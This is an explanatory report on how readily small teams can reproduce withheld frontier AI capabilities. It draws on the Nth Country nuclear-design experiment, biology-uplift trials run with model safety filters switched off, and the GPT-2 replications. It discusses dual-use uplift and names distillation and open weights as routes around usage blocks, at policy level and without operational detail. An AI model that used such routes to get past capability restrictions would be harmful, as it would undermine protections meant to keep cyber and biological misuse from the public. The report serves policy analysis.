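# How easily small outside teams can reproduce withheld frontier AI capabilities

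## What it means to reproduce a withheld AI capability

A withheld AI capability is something a company has shown its AI model can do while keeping the model, or that use of it, from the public. Most companies that do this are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Reproducing such a capability means achieving the same ability without the lab's model. Stealing the model would also spread the capability, but that is a security problem rather than reproduction. The difficulty of reproduction depends heavily on who is trying and how good the copy has to be to count.

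### How a model is made, and what outsiders can get hold of

A modern general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called weights, which together determine the model's output for any input. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting the numbers whenever the output is wrong.

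Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then makes this model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct, such as the answer to a maths problem. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

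Developers surround a finished model with ordinary software, often called scaffolding, which gives the model tools and memory, splits up long tasks, and runs the model many times. This software can improve results substantially. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that generates many candidate proof strategies in parallel, uses further runs of the model to find flaws in them, and merges what is left. On a set of 300 research-level theorem-proving tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% by itself and 54.0% inside this software, with the same weights. A capability therefore depends on the software and the computing power used for each task as well as on the model, and an outsider can improve the software or use more computing power without training anything.

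Most people use a frontier model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. The weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can log or filter requests, fix a weakness or shut off the service. Anthropic pulled earlier versions of its two most powerful models because of government directives and later restored them (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*).

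*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and adapt. The developer cannot recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai can guard its own hosted service but cannot control someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. A team with the weights can retrain the model as it likes and keep it indefinitely, while a team that works through an interface mostly gets outputs, and only for as long as the company is willing to sell them.

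### Forms of withholding

Labs withhold AI capabilities in several ways, and each leaves outsiders with a different starting point. One way is to publish a smaller version first, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the text generator GPT-2. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats that staged release as the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

A lab can also limit a model to chosen users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld in April, says that only partners who maintain important software would get access, and only for cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that there were more than 40 such organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card, its standard document of test results and safety findings, for a model it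 was not putting on general sale.

A lab can also sell the model and block some of what it can do. Nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners. Anthropic said at the launch that the two are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch, and Anthropic rates Fable 5 as effectively equal to Mythos 5 in those sessions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same split, with verification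 programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under this arrangement, most of the model's ability is already on the market, so "reproduction" can only refer to the blocked uses.

Finally, outsiders may know a model only through its results. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unnamed internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company published the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's results on ten more problems in August, this time with proofs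 that a computer can check. Outsiders can inspect this work but cannot give the model problems of their own.

### Three kinds of outsider

In this report, a small outside team has up to a few dozen people and lacks a frontier lab's computing power, private data and unpublished methods. Such a team can try to reproduce a withheld capability in two very different ways.

To reproduce a withheld capability, a small outside team can train a new model from scratch, but it then has to pay for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The team would also have to work out what the lab has not disclosed. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that includes the number of weights, the network's design, and the training data and methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article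 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A team can reproduce a capability more cheaply by building on models that others have released, whether through scaffolding, fine-tuning an open-weight model, or distillation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a state-of-the-art model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But distillation requires outputs from an existing model, so it cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the best one whose outputs the team can obtain.

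The remaining kind of outsider is the well-funded developer, a company outside the leading labs with large computing clusters and staff, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot in China. It can afford pretraining, the most expensive part of the work. If it publishes its weights, small teams anywhere can start from the pretrained model for free.

People often apply an answer about one of these to another. According to the safety report, DeepSeek's V3 model was reportedly fine-tuned on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1, for about $10,000. That figure excludes pretraining, so it is a mistake to conclude that a hobbyist could build a leading model for $10,000 without first having DeepSeek-V3. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" that small teams are shut out, which is true only until somebody publishes a comparable model.

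Forecasts can cause the same confusion. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other AI companies would release models with powers like those of Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. His forecast is about companies with big computing clusters, and a five-person team training from scratch might never build such a model. The forecast also doesn't establish when such a team could download an equivalent, because the other companies may restrict their models too. The same article reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of customers.

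Commey argues that withholding delays only those actors who lack another route, and the model in that paper shows why the routes have to go into the same sum. An actor may get an adequate substitute through its own development, through distillation, through a competitor's release and so on, and has it as soon as the first of these comes through. If each route comes through at a constant yearly rate λ, independently of the others, the rates add, and the expected wait is

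1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years.

In a made-up example, a small team would need ten years on average to succeed from scratch (a rate of 0.1 per year), and a well-funded developer will publish comparable weights after one year on average (a rate of 1 per year). The team's expected wait is 1/1.1 years, or about 11 months. If training from scratch took twenty years on average instead, the expected wait would grow by about two weeks. In practice the routes aren't independent, since one published method can speed up several of them at once, and Commey's model leaves out such common shocks. Even so, when a fast route exists, making a slow one harder adds little to the expected wait.

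### Four standards of success

Claims of reproduction also differ in how much they require of the copy. From weakest to strongest, the outsider's system might do any of the following:

1. **Repeat one published result**: produce the particular proof, program or finding that the lab announced.
2. **Match a benchmark score**: do as well as the lab's model on a fixed set of test tasks.
3. **Match the ability across unseen tasks**: do as well on new tasks of the same kind, which neither the system nor its builders have met.
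4. **Run reliably and affordably**: do this nearly every time, at a price and speed that someone with real work to do would accept.

*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) is a clear example of reproducing a published result. The conjecture concerns how small the set of sums and the set of products of a finite set of numbers can be at the same time. Four mathematicians had disproved it for the real numbers, and an agent built on a non-public Claude Mythos model had then also produced a disproof. Huang gave the statement to GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been on public sale since before the first public proof appeared, and prompted it in three rounds to plan, write and review a proof with web search off. Seven of eight trials gave a correct proof, and the eighth left a gap that the model flagged in its output. One person with a public model reproduced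 the result, but a single theorem doesn't show how GPT-5.5 Pro would compare with Mythos on others.

A benchmark tests a wider range of problems. In the theorem-proving test that Lin and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro with scaffolding scored 54.0%, about the same as Google's heavier reasoning system, Gemini 3.1 DeepThink, used directly (52.0%). When the researchers also chose between proofs from two models, they reached 71.0%, against 68.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. These gaps amount to six and nine problems out of 300. The automated grader that marked the proofs had a reported accuracy of just over 90%, so it may have misjudged more problems than that, and the scores show only that the results were about equal. Systems with equal scores can still differ in ability, because a model may have been trained on the test questions (contamination) and builders tend to tune their software to a public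 test.

Testing whether a team has reproduced a capability requires fresh tasks, and someone must decide which tasks count as part of that capability. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for getting the repairs installed. Commey also distinguishes having a model from being able to use it. Users have effective access to an open model as demanding as Kimi K3 only once they have the hardware and other resources needed to run it.

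An invented example shows how far apart the ends of the scale are. A lab announces that an unreleased model has translated a bank's 1980s accounting program into a modern language, and that the result passes all the bank's tests. Four engineers take an open-weight model, write scaffolding for it, and make 300 attempts on the same program at $2 each. One attempt passes the tests, so they have repeated the published result for $600.

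Next the engineers try a public benchmark of 100 old programs, making 50 attempts at each and using tests to pick the winner. They solve 70, while the lab's model solved 71 with a single attempt at each. On this benchmark, it would be fair to say that four people had matched a frontier lab. An insurance company then sends 50 programs that nobody outside has seen. The lab's model translates 35 of them, and the engineers' system translates 19, again with 50 attempts at each. The engineers have spent $5,000, or about $263 per working program, while the lab, at $5 an attempt, has spent about $7 per working program. The insurer's remaining programs come without tests, so someone would have to read through 50 candidates for each program to find out whether any of them works, and the insurer hires programmers instead.

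The strongest standard for reproducing a capability isn't always the right one. Someone who needs a single proof can use a system that fails 299 times in 300, provided that failed attempts use few resources and a success is easy to recognise. The same is true for some kinds of misuse, but not for a business that depends on every output.

### What outsiders learn from an announcement

Even when a lab releases nothing else, its announcement helps others by showing that the result is possible. Huang told the model in the prompts that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had accepted it. Without this hint, Huang estimates, attempting both a proof and a disproof would roughly double the computing needed. That estimate seems to understate the full advantage, because OpenAI had tried its internal model on a whole collection of Erdős problems, while a team that starts after the announcement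 can spend its entire budget on the one with a known solution.

Outside teams also learn roughly how the lab did it, though labs vary a great deal in how much they disclose. OpenAI explained that its proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffolding to search for proofs, and anyone could see from the published argument that the key idea came from algebraic number theory. Huang describes a later transcript in which a user gave GPT-5.5 Pro that argument and told it to try the same approach on the sum-product conjecture. Huang rightly declines to count this as an autonomous discovery, but a team that only wants the answer can still use the help. Anthropic disclosed much less about Mythos Preview. Nobody could build the model from its description, which says that the training data was a mix of public web material, public and private datasets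 and text generated by other models, and that training was followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning".

The same document does give rivals a target. It reports results on a long list of named tests in programming, mathematics, science and cybersecurity, many of them public. A rival can run the public tests on its own system every week and see how far its scores fall short. However, its system may match the reported scores well before it can do the same work as the withheld system.

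## What tests with weapons show about working from public sources

Long before AI, governments had to judge how long a secret capability would stay out of others' reach. In 1945 the United States showed the world that an atomic bomb worked but kept the methods secret. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, tested how well that secrecy worked by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. The surviving records support a much narrower conclusion than the one people have drawn ever since, that a small group can work out almost anything from a library. Later cases in biology are harder to interpret than either side of the argument usually admits.

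### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons. American analysts worried about which country would be next and how many would follow, and they called this the "Nth country problem". In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore began its experiment in the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published declassified records of the project.

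A country that wants a bomb has to obtain the nuclear material, design a weapon and manufacture it, and the experiment covered only the design. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, describe the goal as a credible design with "a militarily significant yield". Nobody told the physicists how large that was. The proposal only suggested that a few such weapons should make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations.

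The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Dobson had worked on radioactive decay, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. None of them had training in the branches of physics that weapon designers use most.

The physicists could read only unclassified material. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations or experiments, but the staff could use only openly available information and techniques. The staff did exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's records, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist asking is facing the wrong way.

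All contact with the committee that oversaw the project had to be in writing, because the laboratory wanted to prevent what Dobson and colleagues call "well known security leaks", such as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". If an experienced bomb designer looks bored by one idea and alarmed by another, a newcomer can tell which to pursue. If the physicists had talked informally with weapon designers, nobody could have told afterwards how much of the design came from public sources.

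American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who produces it, so the physicists needed a high-level security clearance to read their own work.

The laboratory had expected the project to take a year. The physicists started half-time and submitted a final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Almost half of that went on the final report and other documents, so the design itself took little more than one and a half person-years. The minimum is probably lower, because the physicists chose a harder design than they needed. They acknowledged that they could have finished a simpler one much sooner, but said the harder one had more potential and was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than interesting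 problems.

In April 1967 the physicists submitted their design to a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory's staff told them what would have happened if anyone had built and exploded it. The overseeing committee then gave them a small party, with a cake with "Welcome to the Club" on it.

Livermore counted the experiment as a success. At briefings for government officials in 1968, Frank said the only unclassified facts about it were that the physicists had worked solely from unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that Frank had taken the two remaining physicists aside after their last briefing and said their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

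The government still withholds the design, the list of publications the physicists used, the laboratory's conclusions about whether the design was feasible, and most of the questions and answers from the briefings. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdict. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, reviewed what was then public in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* and found no evidence that the design would have worked as the physicists expected. The readable fragments of the Eby and Germain review show that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

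The records released in 2025 weaken this argument somewhat. Frank said at the time, to audiences cleared to hear the details, that the experiment had succeeded, and his statement is better evidence than an anecdote from decades later. But he didn't define success in any passage the public can read. A reasonable reading is that the laboratory's experts thought the device would have exploded with some force, and that its designers were too sure of how much.

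### Why the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do it

Officials at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. Frank thought they could not. The laboratory hired physicists selectively and was stricter still with postdoctoral researchers, whom it chose for their ability to do independent research. He estimated that the three participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

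The laboratory also paid the physicists, let them use its library of unclassified reports and ran calculations for them on computers that few institutions in the world could have matched in 1965. An equally talented group in a country without such a laboratory would have had a harder time. The physicists' isolation from secret information may not have been perfect. The final report has an appendix on possible security leaks that they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, but the government has removed its contents.

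The biggest help to Dobson and Selden was knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, notes that they knew this from the start, like every would-be bomb builder since 1945. He quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project. Groves testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists could learn more from this than from anything else. The two physicists themselves listed this knowledge as an advantage over the wartime designers at Los Alamos, some of whom were the best physicists in the world but could not be sure that a bomb was possible. They also had two more decades of published physics to draw on. The experiment therefore measured how hard it is to repeat an achievement, which is much easier than achieving it first.

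Livermore also tested only one team, which is too few to estimate a success rate. Even if four in five such teams would have failed, the laboratory had a one-in-five chance of picking one that would succeed.

The experiment left out the industry that the imaginary country would need. An appendix to the report estimates the cost of that industry and concludes that most of the money would go on producing plutonium. A typical plant would cost $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The physicists' three person-years of work would cost almost nothing by comparison, so the experiment showed that a small group could do the cheapest part of the job.

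Students later produced their own designs. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb from public documents for a term paper supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Wellerstein notes that experts objected to this design, and to another by Dimitri Rotow, because its author had no way of knowing whether it would work. The same objection applies to Livermore's design. American and Soviet designers could trust their calculations because they had corrected them against a long series of test explosions, while someone who works only on paper can be wrong for years without finding out.

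### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sociologists have argued more generally that public sources are not enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and contact with practitioners but not from written sources, is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They defined it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). In a newspaper article the same year, they gave the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. Nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

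They concluded from this that if a generation of weapon designers retired without training successors, the world would to some extent have uninvented the bomb. The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again.

Most of the evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is historical. At the start of the Manhattan Project, some physicists thought designing the bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Soviet scientists were some of the best in Europe and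 had Stalin's full backing, but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The four years reflect shortages of both material and skill, and nothing in the record shows how much each contributed.

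A better test comes from Livermore itself, twelve years before the Nth Country Experiment. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that the United States set up the laboratory in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its designers had government backing and could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two nuclear tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. With secrecy and lack of industry ruled out, inexperience can explain the failures, although the designers had also made their task harder by trying something completely different from what Los Alamos had built.

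None of this contradicts the Nth Country Experiment, which stopped at the point where most of the practical skill would have been needed. Frank made much the same point in the briefing, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on the understanding behind them was much harder and at least as important.

Dennis draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi's work and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge mainly delays a weapons programme. It causes more failures in the early stages and raises the cost, but it probably doesn't stop a determined programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The missing skill therefore matters more when the result has to be good, and the same is true of a copied AI capability.

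Tacit knowledge can also stop being necessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a now-routine method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers gradually built that skill into a machine, and today a newcomer only has to learn to use the machine. A lack of skill that keeps people out one year may therefore no longer matter ten years later, even if nobody has trained them.

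*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio, criticizes the term for lumping together skills that differ enormously in how hard they are to learn. It estimates that a beginner picks up basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. It is therefore more useful to ask which skills a particular outcome requires than whether an outsider has tacit knowledge in general. Jia and colleagues think that some dangerous outcomes in biology require only skills that people learn quickly. As evidence that ordinary people can learn them, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022. But those graduates had teachers, and the dispute is about people who don't.

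### Two programmes that tried biology

Sceptics of do-it-yourself weapons often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with thousands of members and estimated wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A trained virologist led its biological work, and a chemist with a master's degree led its work on nerve agents. The sect tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease, but these attempts caused no known deaths. It got further with nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, though a competent state programme could have inflicted a far higher toll. Richard Danzig and colleagues later interviewed former members for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier than biological ones for a group like this.

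Aum had money, staff and several years, and it still failed to make working biological weapons. Lack of skill is only one possible reason. Aum was also a paranoid organisation working in secret under an erratic leader, and its scientists couldn't easily ask outsiders for advice.

Project Bacchus tested whether terrorists could build a plant for making biological weapons without anyone noticing. In 1999 and 2000 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, had a small team set up such a plant in the Nevada desert using equipment that anyone could buy. The New York Times reported in September 2001 that the team had made a harmless stand-in for anthrax, at a cost of about $1.6 million. The equipment was evidently good enough, but the team had government salaries, a secure site and no fear of arrest, and it never had to obtain or handle anything dangerous.

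### A randomised trial with novices

Each of these cases is a single attempt with nothing to compare it to. In 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before they learned which group they were in.

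The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. The organisers set the goals and provided safety training but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which of the supplies on the shelf they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

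The main outcome was success at the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This gap is too small to show that AI made a difference.

The secondary results slightly favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. After the trial, they used a statistical model to pool all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at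 a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

That range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results rule out the idea that mid-2025 AI turned most beginners into competent virologists, but not a moderate effect.

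The internet group is the closest thing to a repeat of the Nth Country Experiment with ordinary people. Working in one laboratory over a summer, from public sources and without a teacher, 5 of 76 completed the core tasks in eight weeks. More than half succeeded at growing cells, which biologists had thought would be difficult because students normally learn it by working beside someone experienced. Jia and colleagues seem to be right that some practical skills can be learned quickly. The other tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected after running pilot tests and consulting experts, so informed people had misjudged the difficulty in both directions.

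Participants also worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. They did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

The trial's most serious limit is its age. It ended in August 2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The work cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Models improve faster than anyone can run a trial like this, so the results already applied to older technology by the time the trial was published in February 2026.

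Some of the failures had little to do with lab technique. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the hands-on part, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. Measured against the original 56, the success rate was only 21%, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle.

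The real rate for hands-on work could be lower than 41%, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect a trial with newer models could find a bigger effect, which is a sensible prediction, but only another laboratory trial can confirm it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold effect.

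AI already helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting full use out of them.

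### What carries over to AI

The distinction between knowing how to build a weapon and having the materials applies well to AI. At Livermore, designing the bomb and writing up the work together took three person-years, while the plutonium plant would have taken hundreds of people and about $600 million in today's money. Training a leading AI model from scratch also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small team cannot avoid most of that cost by being clever. Outsiders who convincingly explain how a withheld model must work may be right, but they have done the equivalent of designing the bomb on paper and still don't have the model.

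Groves's point about the big secret also applies to AI. In 1945 the world learned that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly how powerful it was, and AI labs often reveal at least as much in their announcements.

Nuclear history is a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities can spread, because a trained model can be copied. Once its weights are public, any team with suitable hardware can have the finished product within hours. The download also contains the results of the developer's practical skill, much as a PCR machine contains the skill of expert technicians. A bomb design doesn't come with plutonium, so each new nuclear state has had to make or obtain its own. Nuclear weapons took 19 years to reach five countries, and each had to build an industry first.

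Weapons and AI also differ in how much of the scarce ingredient they need. Physics sets a minimum amount of nuclear material for a weapon, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as training methods improve.

A team that has rebuilt an AI system can also run it right away, see where it fails and try again. The Livermore physicists worked for almost three years without a single test, and had to wait for someone with better calculations to tell them whether they had succeeded. Being able to test so quickly makes an Nth Country Experiment for AI fairly easy to run, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built one. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create specialised biology models from limited public information. Some developers hold back details of such models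 to prevent misuse, and that protection may fail if an agent can work out the missing details.

How relevant the weapons cases are to an AI capability depends on how much physical work it takes to use. Someone using a copied model for biology must still equip a laboratory and keep cells alive, and the 2025 trial suggests that most beginners fail at laboratory work, or did with the models available that summer. Finding software flaws with a copied model takes place almost entirely on a computer and requires very little manual skill and no scarce materials like plutonium.

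## Withheld models that outsiders rebuilt, 2019 to 2024

Outsiders rebuilt several withheld AI models within two years. The best-known cases are two text generators, an image generator and a program that predicts the shapes of molecules. All of them are far behind today's systems, and the prices below are from that period. The cases still show how long different kinds of outsiders took, what they spent and how close their copies came to the originals.

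### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though users often needed a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company worried that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI published a paper on the method and a version of the model with about 8% as many weights, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but hoped that withholding these would limit how many did so at first.

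Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to say publicly that he had replicated the 1.5B version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, mostly in April and May. Google provided the expensive part, computing power, for free through a programme that lends its AI chips to researchers. For about a week he had access to a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. He had never worked with those chips or with GPT-2's type of neural network. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

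Leahy's model was the right size, but it was nowhere near as good. Researchers measure how well a model predicts real text by its perplexity. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

With OpenAI's help, Leahy compared his model with GPT-2 on three standard tests and published the results in an *Addendum*. GPT-2 had perplexities of 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model had 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 10 equally likely words. Leahy doubted that his model could generate text even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public.

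OpenAI's paper had left out some of the training settings, so Leahy, a student working in his spare time, had to guess them. He also collected his own web pages and used a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he could find. He hadn't noticed how weak the model was because he had accidentally tested it partly on text from its training data. Without the comparison, he might have been credited with reproducing GPT-2. He thought the faults were easy to fix, but decided not to fix them or release the model.

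Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, a full-size replication of GPT-2, on 22 August 2019, just over six months after OpenAI announced the original. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a half-size version of GPT-2 and noted that nobody had yet released a full-size model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. WIRED reported that Google had provided this computing for free as well.

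The pair had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its training settings. They also used the program that OpenAI had released for turning text into numbers, and collected web pages as OpenAI's paper described, by following links that Reddit users had voted for. The paper gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned the pages. Gokaslan and colleagues dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and set no maximum length. A sample that OpenAI later published contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. They wrote to OpenAI several times with questions and got no answer.

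Despite these differences, Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that, judging by the figures, the copy seemed slightly less powerful than GPT-2, and that nobody had had time to test it properly. There was no evidence yet about how the two compared outside these benchmarks. OpenAI released the original in November, which left little reason to test the copy further.

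The copy also added less to what the public already had than its size suggests. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2, and OpenAI published the average scores in November. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version 6.72. OpenAI had released the half-size version two days before OpenGPT-2 came out, so anyone who wanted to produce fake news could already generate text that was almost as credible.

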